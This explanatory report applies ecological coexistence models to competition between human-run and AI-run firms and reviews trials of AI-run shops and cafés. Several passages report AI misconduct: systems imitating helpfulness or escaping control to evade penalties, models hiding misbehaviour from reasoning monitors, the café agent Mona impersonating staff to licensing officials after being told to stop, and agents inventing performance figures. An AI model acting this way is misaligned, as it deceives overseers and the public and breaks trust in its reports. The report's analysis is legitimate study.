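Suppose a market has an average of 100 orders a week. When demand is steady, a human-run firm makes a weekly profit of 10 and an AI-run firm makes 9. When orders alternate between 50 and 150, the human-run firm makes 5 in slow weeks and only 11 in busy ones, because it cannot hire fast enough, so its average falls to 8. The AI-run firm can run extra copies of its AI in busy weeks, so it makes 3 and 15 and still averages 9, which makes it the more profitable firm when demand varies.

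This mechanism allows coexistence only if each type, when common, creates the conditions that favour the other. AI-run firms would have to make demand steadier, and human-run firms would have to let it swing. That is possible, since firms that adjust quickly might prevent shortages. But if many AI-run firms used the same model and all cut prices in the same week, they would create the swings they profit from, and the mechanism would work against human-run firms.

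Letten, Dhami and colleagues (2018), in *Species coexistence through simultaneous fluctuation-dependent mechanisms*, measured relative nonlinearity in yeasts that live in flower nectar. They grew four species separately at different sugar levels and used the results to simulate all six pairs. Every two days, a fifth of each culture moved to fresh nectar, as if carried by a pollinator. No pair coexisted at a constant sugar level, but two pairs did when the level alternated between 10% and 50%. In one of these pairs, one species needed the storage effect to recover from low numbers and the other needed relative nonlinearity, so neither mechanism alone would have let the pair coexist.

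When Letten and colleagues then grew the species together, 83% of the outcomes matched the simulations. The pair that needed both mechanisms coexisted for the full 24 days in three of four cultures, but in only four of eight when they repeated the test.

Coexistence of this kind may not last once the competitors can change. In *On the Sympatric Evolution and Evolutionary Stability of Coexistence by Relative Nonlinearity*, Hartig, Münkemüller and colleagues (2014) modelled species that could evolve to grow faster when resources were plentiful, but only by growing more slowly when they were scarce. Many pairs of opposite strategies coexisted, but an intermediate strategy usually displaced both. The models assumed non-overlapping generations and a constant resource supply. Among firms, the intermediate strategy might be to stay human-run and rent AI systems for busy weeks. Firms that did this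 could displace both firms that never use AI and AI-run firms.

### Coexistence across places

Two competitors can share a region if each does better in a different part of it. A rare species that specializes in dry ground faces little competition there, because its rival is concentrated on wet ground. Ecologists call this the spatial storage effect. In a related mechanism, *growth-density covariance*, a rare species gains by concentrating where it grows best.

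Suppose human-run firms grow by 10% a year in one country and shrink by 20% a year in another. If they are spread evenly between the two, they shrink by 5% overall. If 80% of them are in the first country, they grow by (0.8 × 10%) − (0.2 × 20%) = 4%.

The places must favour different competitors. *Resource competition and coexistence in heterogeneous metacommunities* analyzes a model in which places differ only in how quickly they supply resources. The places don't affect any species directly, so the model has no spatial storage effect. Similarly, a mix of rich and poor cities would not by itself protect human-run firms if AI-run firms had the advantage in both.

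Researchers have seldom measured these mechanisms fully. According to Barabás and colleagues, Anna Sears and Chesson removed neighbouring plants in the Chihuahuan Desert to see how competition varied from spot to spot. The tendency of competition to be strongest in good spots reduced flower production by about 20% in the most common species and had no effect on one that had recently become rare. A spatial storage effect requires this pattern, but converting the result into a growth rate would take further measurements.

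Other field studies suggest how a refuge might work. *Niche partitioning between close relatives suggests trade-offs between adaptation to local environments* describes two related monkeyflowers that share a meadow, where neither limits itself more than it limits the other. One also grows in seeps and the other along streams, and seeds from these habitats may keep both in the meadow. In *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*, the native plant wins in direct competition, yet both grow in the same patches of oak savanna. The hypothesis is that the introduced plant survives on drier or shallower soil and spreads from there.

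For firms, the separate habitats could be jurisdictions. If one country required people to make the decisions in law firms and another did not, human-run law firms could survive in the first. However, an AI-run firm can sell into a country without moving there, so the law would have to cover services that customers buy from abroad. Human-run firms would also be less likely than the monkeyflowers to spread from their refuge, because a law firm has no reason to keep opening branches that lose money, whereas plants scatter seeds even where the seedlings will be outcompeted. The refuge might therefore do little for human-run firms in other countries.

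### Predators that attack the commonest species

Predators can save a weaker competitor if they concentrate on whichever prey is common. *Coexistence research requires more interdisciplinary communication* (Hawlena, 2022) lists two ways this can happen. A generalist predator may switch to the most abundant prey and ignore rare ones, or each prey may have its own specialized enemy that multiplies along with it.

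Viruses that infect bacteria are enemies of the second kind. In laboratory experiments in the 1970s, fast-growing *E. coli* vulnerable to a virus coexisted with slower-growing, more resistant strains when nutrients were limited. Work in 2023 on coastal seawater found that some slow-growing bacteria were abundant because viruses killed few of them, while faster-growing kinds were rare because viruses killed many. Viruses seem to have less control over bacteria in the human gut.

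Predators do not always help competing species coexist. *Temporally auto-correlated predator attacks structure ecological communities* describes the P* rule, a counterpart of Tilman's R* rule. If two prey species share a predator and nothing else limits them, the species that can support more predators excludes the other. A regulation that applies to every firm could have a similar effect. Suppose scandals at AI-run firms led governments to demand detailed records of every decision, whoever made it. AI-run firms might produce those records with almost no effort, while small human-run firms spent hours on them each week. The regulation would then put the human-run firms at a disadvantage, even though they had not caused the scandals.

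### Flat and rising burdens

A regulator could impose a burden on AI-run firms alone. The form of the burden determines whether it stabilizes coexistence. A flat tax acts like a higher death rate, which changed the fitness ratio but not the niche overlap in the earlier food model.

Let H and A be the sizes of the human-run and AI-run populations, and suppose that nothing separates their niches:

growth rate of human-run firms = 0.10 − 0.10H − 0.10A

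growth rate of AI-run firms = 0.12 − 0.10H − 0.10A

All four competition coefficients are the same, so the niche overlap is 1. A flat tax that lowers AI-run firms' growth rate by t changes 0.12 to 0.12 − t and leaves the coefficients alone. The overlap stays at 1, and the two can't coexist stably at any level of tax. A burden that rises with the size of the AI-run population, uA, changes the equation to

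growth rate of AI-run firms = 0.12 − 0.10H − (0.10 + u)A

It increases the effect of AI-run firms on themselves, which lowers the overlap. The table shows how fast each type grows when it is rare and the other fills the market.

| Burden on AI-run firms | Human-run firms when rare | AI-run firms when rare | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.02 | +0.02 | AI-run firms win |
| Flat, 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 | AI-run firms win more slowly |
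| Flat, 0.03 | +0.01 | −0.01 | Human-run firms win |
| Rising, 0.05A | +0.02 | +0.02 | Both persist, with 60% human-run |

The rising burden lowers the overlap to 0.82 and changes the fitness ratio from 1.2 to 0.98, so it is equalizing as well as stabilizing. The burden settles at 0.02, which equals the AI-run firms' advantage. If that advantage doubled, the human-run share would fall to 20%, but human-run firms would survive without any change in the rule. A flat tax would need constant adjustment just to keep the two sides level.

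Customers would get less under this protection, because the mixed market stops at a total size of 1, while AI-run firms alone would have reached 1.2. Like other equalizing changes, a flat tax can also be enough for coexistence if something else already separates the niches.

### Two existing rules

In 2021 Poland introduced a retail tax whose rate rises with sales. A retailer pays nothing on its first 17 million złoty of monthly sales, 0.8% on sales between 17 and 170 million, and 1.4% above that. Unlike the rising burden in the table, the tax depends on the size of each firm, not on the combined size of a population. It therefore protects small firms from large ones, whoever runs them. A thousand small AI-run shops could take over a town's retail trade without paying the tax, while a large human-run chain would pay the top rate.

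Canadian radio quotas limit the combined share of foreign music. From 1971, Canada required stations to fill at least 30% of their music time with Canadian recordings, and in 1999 it raised the figure to 35% for popular music on commercial radio. The rule constrains a station only when foreign music would push Canadian music below that level. A government could similarly reserve a fifth of its contracts for human-run firms. AI-run firms could not take those contracts however cheap they became, so the rule would reduce their effect on human-run firms. This would lower the overlap between the two groups, as would increasing the effect of AI-run firms on each other.

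Officials could classify a recording by facts such as who wrote and performed it. A quota for human-run firms would be harder to enforce because, as noted earlier, it is difficult to check who really makes a firm's decisions.

### When dominant firms shape the rules

Viruses multiply when their hosts do, but regulation doesn't automatically get stricter as an industry grows. A larger industry has more money for lobbying, more employees who vote, and more customers who would notice if it closed, so its regulatory burden may fall as its share rises.

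In the equations above, suppose AI-run firms start with a burden of 0.03, and lobbying reduces it by 0.02 for each unit of A:

growth rate of AI-run firms = 0.09 − 0.10H − 0.08A

AI-run firms now limit themselves less than they limit human-run firms, and the overlap rises to 1.12. A few AI-run firms entering a human-run market would shrink by 1% a year, and a few human-run firms entering an AI-run market would shrink by about 1.3%. Neither type can invade, so whichever gets far enough ahead wins. When the market is full, the tipping point is an AI-run share of one half. A rule that had kept AI-run firms out for years could permanently stop working after a temporary surge in their numbers, such as one after a shortage of workers.

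Large firms can also get help from their own governments. Canada planned to collect a 3% tax on the revenue that large digital companies, many of them American, earned from Canadian users. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, so the day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. These companies were not AI-run, but a country that tried to limit AI-run firms based abroad could face similar pressure.

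Human-run firms can lobby too, and they start with nearly all the market. They could probably most easily win a rising burden or a quota while AI-run firms were still few and the rule would cost those firms little. But human-run firms might see little need for such a rule then, and many of their owners might be planning to convert.

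## When AI systems still depend on people

Laws that protect human-run firms may weaken as AI-run firms gain political influence. But people would still have leverage as long as AI-run firms needed something from them, such as repairs after a failure. In biology, relationships in which two species need each other can break down when one finds a substitute for what the other provides.

### How mutualism decays

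In a mutualism, two species benefit each other, so their competition coefficients are negative. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* explains that this doesn't make the relationship secure, because natural selection favors partners that invest as little as possible. A partner that takes the benefits without giving any in return has an immediate advantage.

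Clover, for example, depends on bacteria called rhizobia that live in nodules on its roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon. Fertilizer gives the plant another source of nitrogen. For *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) took soil from Michigan plots that had been fertilized with nitrogen for 33 years and from unfertilized plots beside them. They added bacteria from each soil to clover seedlings grown without fertilizer.

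The clover's main bacterial partner was about a third as common in the fertilized field soil. A set of genes typical of poor partners was more than 28 times as common in the nodules of plants that received bacteria from that soil. Each change accounted for about half of the clover's lost growth. These seedlings needed the bacteria as much as earlier clover did, but decades of fertilizer had left them with fewer and worse partners.

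Fertilizer may not always have this effect. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* cites a field study in which crop management made little difference to the mutualism, though the treatments also changed the soil in other ways. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* reports that stress ended a partnership between bacteria that exchanged amino acids, and suggests that self-sufficiency may be the best response to stress when the partnership limits how well both sides can adapt. In *Differences in the fitness effects of traded resources shape traits and persistence*, the microbes that suffered most without the traded nutrients were more likely to die out.

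Some mutualisms are durable, however. Plants and the fungi on their roots have traded nutrients for over 400 million years. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (Grasso, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) models this trade without letting either side choose its partners. In the model, feedback between the partners' fitness could explain stable mutualism, but also extinction and temporary parasitism.

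### Why selection might favour helping people

Lo and Zhao ask when AI systems that depend on people would evolve to benefit those people. In their model, an AI lineage is a family of systems that share a heritable pattern of behaviour, such as models from the same training recipe. They measure a lineage's size in instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. In every cycle of training and deployment, an instance either uses some of its resources to help people or uses all of them to replicate itself.

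When AI systems depend on people, selection favours helping people only if the helpful lineage gains something that its rivals don't. If help makes people more numerous or capable, and they then support all AI lineages equally, the helpful lineage uses resources to help while its rivals share the benefit.

In the model, that advantage comes from shared failures, which can stop every instance of a lineage at once. Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal cycles, but if people mainly restore the instances that helped them, more of the lineage survives a failure.

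When people provide only this restoration, and they favour helpful instances at least slightly, the long-run growth of a lineage is highest at

favoured share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

The favoured share is the fraction of the lineage's instances that help people. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is 0, and if it gives more than 1, the share is 1. The symbols are:

- p, the chance of a shared failure in each cycle
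- c, the fraction of its normal replication that an instance gives up by helping
- s, the chance that people restore a helpful instance after a failure (they restore an unhelpful one with chance 1 − s, so s = 1 means perfect targeting and s = 0.5 means none)
- h, the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by people's capacity to restore it

The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance. Mistakes in targeting reduce this value because unhelpful instances then get some of the protection. The lineage's ability to restore itself also reduces it, because the lineage then needs less insurance.

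### A worked case

Let p be 0.02, so a failure happens once every 50 cycles on average, and let c be 0.10. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the favoured share is 0.02/0.10 = 0.20.

The table shows why a mixture does best. It gives the size of each lineage after 49 normal cycles and one failure, relative to an unhelpful lineage that never had a failure. For simplicity, each restored instance counts as one.

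| Helpful share | After 49 normal cycles | Fraction restored after the failure | Final size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.039 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.074 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| 1.00 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

A lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure, while one that always helps grows too slowly between failures.

If the lineage can restore itself at a tenth of the human rate (h = 0.1), the favoured share falls to 0.20 − (0.98 × 0.1) = 0.102, about half its previous value. It reaches zero at an h of about 0.204, so even perfect targeting can't preserve any helpful behaviour once AI does about a fifth as much restoration as people. Targeting errors matter almost as much. Without any self-restoration, the favoured share is 0.146 if s is 0.95 and zero if s is below about 0.855.

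These results assume that instances act independently. If all the instances in a lineage make the same choice in each cycle, the lineage can't hedge by having some help while others don't, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. Under Lo and Zhao's formula for that case, with perfect targeting and the same p and c, selection favours never helping once h exceeds about 0.006. A company whose copies all follow one central policy would be closer to this case.

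### How much help people need

As noted in the first section, selection may favour too little help for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity increases human population growth, that unhelpful activity reduces it, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. The share of helpful activity that people need is then

required share = (d − n/x) / (b + d)

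Here b is the benefit of helpful activity to human growth per unit of exposure to AI, and d is the harm from unhelpful activity, measured the same way. The human population's growth rate without AI is n, and the maximum exposure is x.

As a made-up example, suppose that b is 0.20, d is 0.05, n is 0.02 and x is 1. The required share is (0.05 − 0.02)/0.25 = 0.12. The favoured share of 0.20 is high enough, so at maximum exposure the human population grows by 0.02 + (0.20 × 0.20) − (0.80 × 0.05) = 0.02, or about 2% per human generation. The favoured share of 0.102 is too low, and the population shrinks by about 0.4% per generation.

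So with these numbers, AI's help becomes too small to sustain people once h passes about 0.08, well before AI stops helping altogether. Even then, the human population declines towards zero only if AI can also outgrow it without human help. If AI depends completely on people to restore it, and their ability to do so disappears as their numbers fall, a human decline leaves AI unable to recover from failures. AI then shrinks and does less harm, which keeps the human population from dying out.

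Chance affects the outcome in less extreme cases. Lo and Zhao simulated a world in which AI could restore itself and human restoration capacity grew with the human population. In one run, five failures in the first human generation held AI back long enough for people to multiply and for the favoured share to rise above the required share. Another run began identically but had only one failure, and people declined towards extinction. The favoured share passed the required share within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

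Nobody knows realistic values for most of these quantities. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from wide ranges, assuming no self-restoration. The helpful share that selection favoured exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of them, a figure they warn against reading as a probability. It rose to 36.4% when people also rewarded the instances they judged helpful in normal cycles with extra resources equal to 20% of normal replication. In the worked case, a 10% reward with perfect targeting would fully offset what instances lose by helping, and selection would favour a population in which every instance is helpful. Regular rewards may therefore do more to sustain helpfulness than rescue after rare failures does.

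### How the protection fails

AI lineages may invest in their own recovery, for example by maintaining backups. If self-restoration takes no resources, their help to people declines gradually as self-restoration improves. If it does take resources, the change is abrupt. In the worked case with perfect targeting, the best lineage spends 2% of its normal resources on protection. The whole 2% goes to helping people until backups provide more protection per unit of resources, and then it all goes to backups.

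Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed total amount, each instance gets less as instances multiply. If h starts at 0.1, doubling the AI population raises it to 0.2 and cuts the favoured share from 0.102 to 0.004. This applies to work such as replacing damaged hardware, where technicians' time is limited, but not to software fixes, because one patch can serve a million copies.

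People may also stop rewarding helpful systems. Working out which systems helped takes effort, and the benefits reach people who made no effort. In the model, people who target their restoration at helpful systems have fewer descendants if they get no private benefit from the effort, so they eventually disappear. Targeting can survive if it brings a private benefit, but only once enough people do it. In the worked case without self-restoration, more than 71% of people would have to target perfectly for selection to favour any help at all, if the rest restored systems at random. Real societies don't have to rely on inherited behaviour, since they can tax everyone to pay for inspectors. Free riding then becomes a political problem, because each voter has little reason to check whether the inspectors do their job.

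Direct control can fail when evaluators make mistakes. Suppose people cut the replication of any system they judge unhelpful and misjudge 10% of cases. Genuinely helping reduces a system's replication by 10%, convincingly imitating help reduces it by 15%, and replicating outside human control reduces it by 20%. The table gives Lo and Zhao's growth figures for each strategy, relative to an unhelpful system without a penalty.

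| Penalty | Unhelpful | Helpful | Imitates help | Escapes control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Genuinely helping is the best strategy for an AI system only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a weaker penalty, the system does better by being openly unhelpful. With a stronger one, helpful systems lose so much when evaluators misjudge them that imitating help becomes safer. If evaluators misjudged only 5% of cases, helping would be the best strategy at any penalty above about 11%, so improving evaluation would be safer than increasing the penalty.

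There is some evidence for this kind of response. Lo and Zhao cite research in which developers penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. That happened during training, whereas the table describes selection among lineages.

Even successful control may have no lasting effect. If people lift the penalties and then restore all systems alike, a fully helpful lineage whose helpfulness shrinks it by 5% per cycle relative to an unhelpful one will fall to about 8% of its original relative size after 50 cycles. Lo and Zhao estimate that a human generation contains 25 to 120 such cycles.

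### A model that relies on governance

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) also treats the relationship as a conditional mutualism but gives institutions a larger role. AI systems provide services such as prediction and physical assistance, and depend on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. The model scores how well each side's supply matches the other's demand, averages the two scores, and multiplies the average by how much contact the two sides have.

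The state of the whole society, x, includes the physical viability, trust and legitimacy of every person and AI system, along with how far each AI system has developed. It changes according to

dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

where b is outside support and ν limits runaway growth. The matrix A combines four influences:

A = Q + γG + λK − δM

Q is self-limitation, G is governance, K is the penalty for conflict and M is mutual benefit. The weights γ, λ and δ set the strength of G, K and M.

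If A is positive definite (roughly, if the restraints outweigh mutual reinforcement in every direction), the society has one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. In a simplified version with one person and one AI system, suppose each has a self-limitation of 1 and mutual benefit has a strength of 1.2. Without governance, the condition fails because 1 is less than 1.2. Governance with a strength of 0.5 raises the restraint to 1.5, so the condition holds.

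This result doesn't provide much evidence that governance works, because the equations define governance as a restraint. Chakraborty calls any unchanging state a coexistence equilibrium, even if people are doing badly in it, so stability isn't necessarily good for people. The equations also make every person and AI system move towards higher values of a single shared objective, so no system can gain by neglecting people. Lo and Zhao's model is more informative on this point, because they use it to study when neglect is advantageous.

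In Chakraborty's simulations, 52.5% of the starting conditions tested led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination, and 7.0% to a state with little benefit to either side. The outcome depended mainly on how developed AI was at the start. Since different starting points led to different outcomes, the simulated society can't have met the condition for a single stable equilibrium. An index of coexistence reached 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none, and 0.352 with excessive governance, which held back AI development. Chakraborty presents the simulations as tests of the model's logic, not as measurements of real societies.

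Chakraborty wants to divide oversight among developers, the organizations that use AI, regulators and the public, so that it doesn't depend on one fragile institution. But he takes the strength of governance as given in his proofs and leaves how governments and firms would set it to future research. The model therefore can't show whether governance would survive lobbying by the firms it restrains.

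### What AI-run firms need from people

Both models describe AI systems and human populations, and Lo and Zhao say that theirs leaves out selection through the organizations that develop and deploy AI, so applying the models to AI-run firms is an inference. It also requires distinguishing people from human-run organizations, which neither model does, because an AI-run firm can serve people well while taking every customer from human-run firms. The firm's dependence on people protects human-run organizations only if people use their leverage to protect them, or if the firm needs those organizations.

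Owners have the most direct leverage, since they can replace the AI system or put people back in charge. They can also judge fairly accurately whether the system has served them. But most owners want profit, so they would reward a system for beating human-run competitors. After a serious failure, some owners might prefer to reopen the firm under human managers. The human-run population would then gain members by conversion, if experienced managers were still available.

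Customers reward firms in normal times, and in Lo and Zhao's model such rewards can support far more helpful behaviour than rescue alone. They give AI-run firms a strong reason to please customers but little reason to leave room for human-run rivals. In the tax-return example, where human-run firms cost $20 more, suppose each of 10,000 customers would pay $30 to keep those firms in business. They would all be better off if everyone paid the extra $20. But a single purchase hardly affects whether those firms survive, so each customer has a reason to choose the AI-run firm and save $20. Customers who prefer dealing with a person are an exception, because they get that benefit themselves.

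AI-run firms also need courts to enforce their contracts. A court that enforces every valid contract is like a population that restores all AI systems alike, where s is 0.5, because the firms' dependence on it doesn't influence how they behave. A legislature could change this by making some contracts enforceable only if a person had made the main decisions. AI-run firms might then reduce their dependence on courts by settling disputes through private arbitration, or imitate compliance by hiring a manager to sign whatever the AI system recommends.

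Repair is the most promising case, because AI-run firms might need human-run organizations to do it. Suppose that human-run companies maintain the data centres that AI-run firms use, and that

growth rate of human-run repair companies = −0.02 − 0.10H + eA

where H and A are the sizes of the two populations and e measures how much repair work each unit of A provides. (The numbers are again made up.) If A is 1 and e is 0.05, the repair companies settle at an H of 0.3. If better equipment reduces e to 0.03, they settle at 0.1. At 0.02 or below they die out, although the AI-run firms still need 40% as much outside repair as before.

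As with the clover, the repair companies might not recover quickly if demand returned, because their technicians would have retired or found other work. If AI-run firms hired the technicians themselves, e could fall just as far without any advance in equipment or robotics.

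## What has been observed so far

So far, AI-run firms have depended on people for much more than repairs. By late 2026, AI systems had taken charge of vending machines, a shop, a café and a few online businesses, while people stocked the shelves, signed the leases and stepped in when something went wrong. The best-documented cases come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how well AI systems can run organizations.

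### A vending machine

In early 2025, Andon Labs and the AI developer Anthropic set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A version of Anthropic's Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, but the shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. After this first phase, Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

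In the second phase, Claudius used newer models and better tools. It could always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counts these procedures among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. A second AI system acting as chief executive was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both used the same underlying model.

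Claudius still had to check with a person before buying anything. Employees also stopped it from signing an onion contract banned by a 1958 American law, and from hiring a guard for less than California's minimum wage. It therefore had less authority than an ordinary shop manager, and its conditions were easier because its customers worked in the same building. When reporting the profits, Anthropic didn't mention deducting the cost of computing or of the employees' time.

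### A shop and a café

Andon Labs next ran trials that involved rent, wages and walk-in customers. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. It gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, and told the agent to run a shop. Luna orders stock, sets prices, plans shifts and does the bookkeeping for the shop, Andon Market.

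etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 in revenue, spent about the same on AI, and had just over $60,000 of its budget left. These figures probably understate the loss. If the revenue went back into the budget, the shop had spent about $60,000 from it. Rent and AI would account for $57,500 of that, leaving almost nothing for wages, stock and fittings, so Andon Labs was probably paying some costs separately. Even free AI would not have made the shop profitable, because the rent alone was nearly twice the revenue.

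Some of the shop's problems were basic. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found no other customers when he arrived on a sunny afternoon. To buy a soda, he had to order it from Luna by telephone while a human clerk stood at the counter.

It isn't clear how much of the shop Luna runs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes most decisions on suppliers, prices, orders and shifts without human input and consults a board about strategic questions. The post is weak evidence because it is the AI system's own account. The reporter, by contrast, thought people had to approve every decision, and the clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store".

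Luna seems to control stock and prices, but it shares authority over the staff with Andon Labs. In August Luna dismissed an employee for lateness and other misconduct, but Andon Labs formally employs everyone and has intervened several times when Luna overlooked labour law. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, describes its businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but that description seems too strong for this shop.

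Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in early sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money spent went on setup. Many customers enjoyed the novelty, so early sales may have been a poor guide to lasting demand. Tuutti's (2026) *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* reported that by November, most days brought fewer than 10 purchases. On many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

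Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to a post by Andon Labs that Willison (2026) quotes. More seriously, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to alcohol licensing officials, and did so again under another name after the company told it to stop.

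Andon Labs doesn't consider the café a commercial venture and uses both businesses to find out how AI systems fail. A company that designed an AI-run shop for profit might do better, though perhaps at its employees' expense. Luna gave no warnings for 27 late arrivals, and Petersson says that more ruthless models made more money in tests. His account gives some support to Hendrycks's worry that competition would select for AI systems that treat people badly.

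### Online businesses and mixed firms

AI-run online businesses haven't been profitable, even though they avoid rent and physical work. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think of their own business ideas and compete to make the most real profit. Eight of the businesses it lists, including one that prints same-day funeral programmes, had made 11 sales in total and lost $18 to $503 each.

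The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, almost entirely with AI agents and served as chief executive alongside one of them. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the company had earned nothing by May 2026. The agents regularly invented facts, including a 40% improvement in the app's performance when nobody had worked on it. LinkedIn banned the agents' profiles under its rules against bots, a barrier that human founders don't face.

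More trials are likely. In September 2026 Andon Labs released Pion, a platform that lets others hand a business over to its agents, though *Andon Labs lance Pion* describes it as a research preview with a waiting list. Another start-up, Skyfall AI, plans to buy a small online company for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. According to HotNews.ro's *Un startup oferă un milion de dolari pentru o afacere*, Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue in six months. This would test conversion, since the company would already have customers when the AI took over.

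Some human-run firms that use AI heavily are growing fast. CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání* cites the payments company Stripe, which found that the number of one-person companies with annual sales above $1 million had doubled in two years. One founder, Ben Broca, expects sales of about $10 million this year from Polsia, which he runs from his living room. Polsia sells AI tools that run the daily operations of small firms. It lost money on many customers until Broca switched to free open-source models.

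These trials bear on the first half of the invasion test, and they suggest that AI-run firms cannot yet grow unaided in an ordinary market. The office vending machines became profitable, but under unusual conditions. The shop and the café have survived on Andon Labs' money.

### Markets with AI-made products

There are too few AI-run firms to have changed any market, so the closest evidence comes from markets where AI-made products compete with human-made ones. Most studies of these markets compare products or workers rather than firms. An illustrator who sells AI-generated pictures still has a human-run business, and a customer who drafts a letter with ChatGPT instead of hiring a writer has not bought from an AI-run firm.

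Some human producers seem to have left image marketplaces. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large online marketplace after it admitted AI-generated images. The number of images for sale rose sharply and total sales increased, but the number of images made without AI fell. This looks like the start of exclusion, although artists may instead have sold their work elsewhere or started using AI themselves.

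For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists. Most strongly opposed using generative AI, and respondents reported fewer job opportunities and more stress. Some felt pressure from clients, bosses or colleagues to use AI. A survey of working professionals cannot show how many artists have already left the profession.

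In music, human producers have kept nearly all the listening even as the number of AI-made tracks has grown rapidly. The French streaming service Deezer reported that fully AI-generated tracks rose from about 10% of daily uploads in January 2025 to 34% that November, or about 50,000 tracks a day. These tracks received about 0.5% of streams. Deezer judged up to 70% of those streams fraudulent, meaning that someone had used bots to play the tracks and collect royalties. Genuine listening to AI tracks may therefore have been as low as 0.15% of all streams.

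In a survey for Deezer of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% could not tell AI-generated tracks from human ones, so listeners' ability to recognize human music probably doesn't explain human musicians' share of listening. But Deezer left AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and established musicians already had audiences. Human musicians' share might therefore fall on a service that recommended both kinds equally.

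Human workers lost some of their business on freelance platforms. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on Upwork before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Those in the most affected occupations, such as writing, got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to freelancers in less affected ones. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for work that AI could easily automate had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work.

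Some demand moved to other segments. In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), Ole Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell 20% to 50% below its expected level, while demand for chatbot development nearly tripled. The study tracked job posts, so it doesn't show whether any translators learned to build chatbots. All three freelance studies cover the period soon after ChatGPT's release, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now.

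### Designing an invasion test for organizations

These studies record what happened to human producers while they were still common. The second half of the invasion test requires a market already filled by AI, and none exists yet. Researchers could estimate the result by comparing places where human-run firms hold different market shares.

Researchers would choose one service and record, in many towns, human-run firms' share of sales and how fast those firms' sales grow, counting each firm that becomes AI-run as a loss. They would then remove trends that affect every town, such as falling AI prices, and allow for changes in local demand. If human-run firms grow faster, or shrink more slowly, where they are rarer, something is stabilizing their population.

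The table shows made-up results for two services, with these trends already removed and total sales steady.

| Human-run share of the market | Growth of human-run bookkeepers | Growth of human-run translators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | −8.0% | −4.6% |
| 60% | −5.0% | −3.4% |
| 30% | −2.0% | −2.2% |
| Near zero (extrapolated) | +1.0% | −1.0% |

At high shares, the bookkeepers are declining much faster than the translators. But the bookkeepers would start growing again if they became rare enough, and would settle at 10% of the market, while the translators would eventually disappear. A forecast based only on how fast each group was declining in a typical town would therefore be wrong. The most important row is also the hardest to estimate because it lies outside the data, and an error of just over one percentage point would reverse either result.

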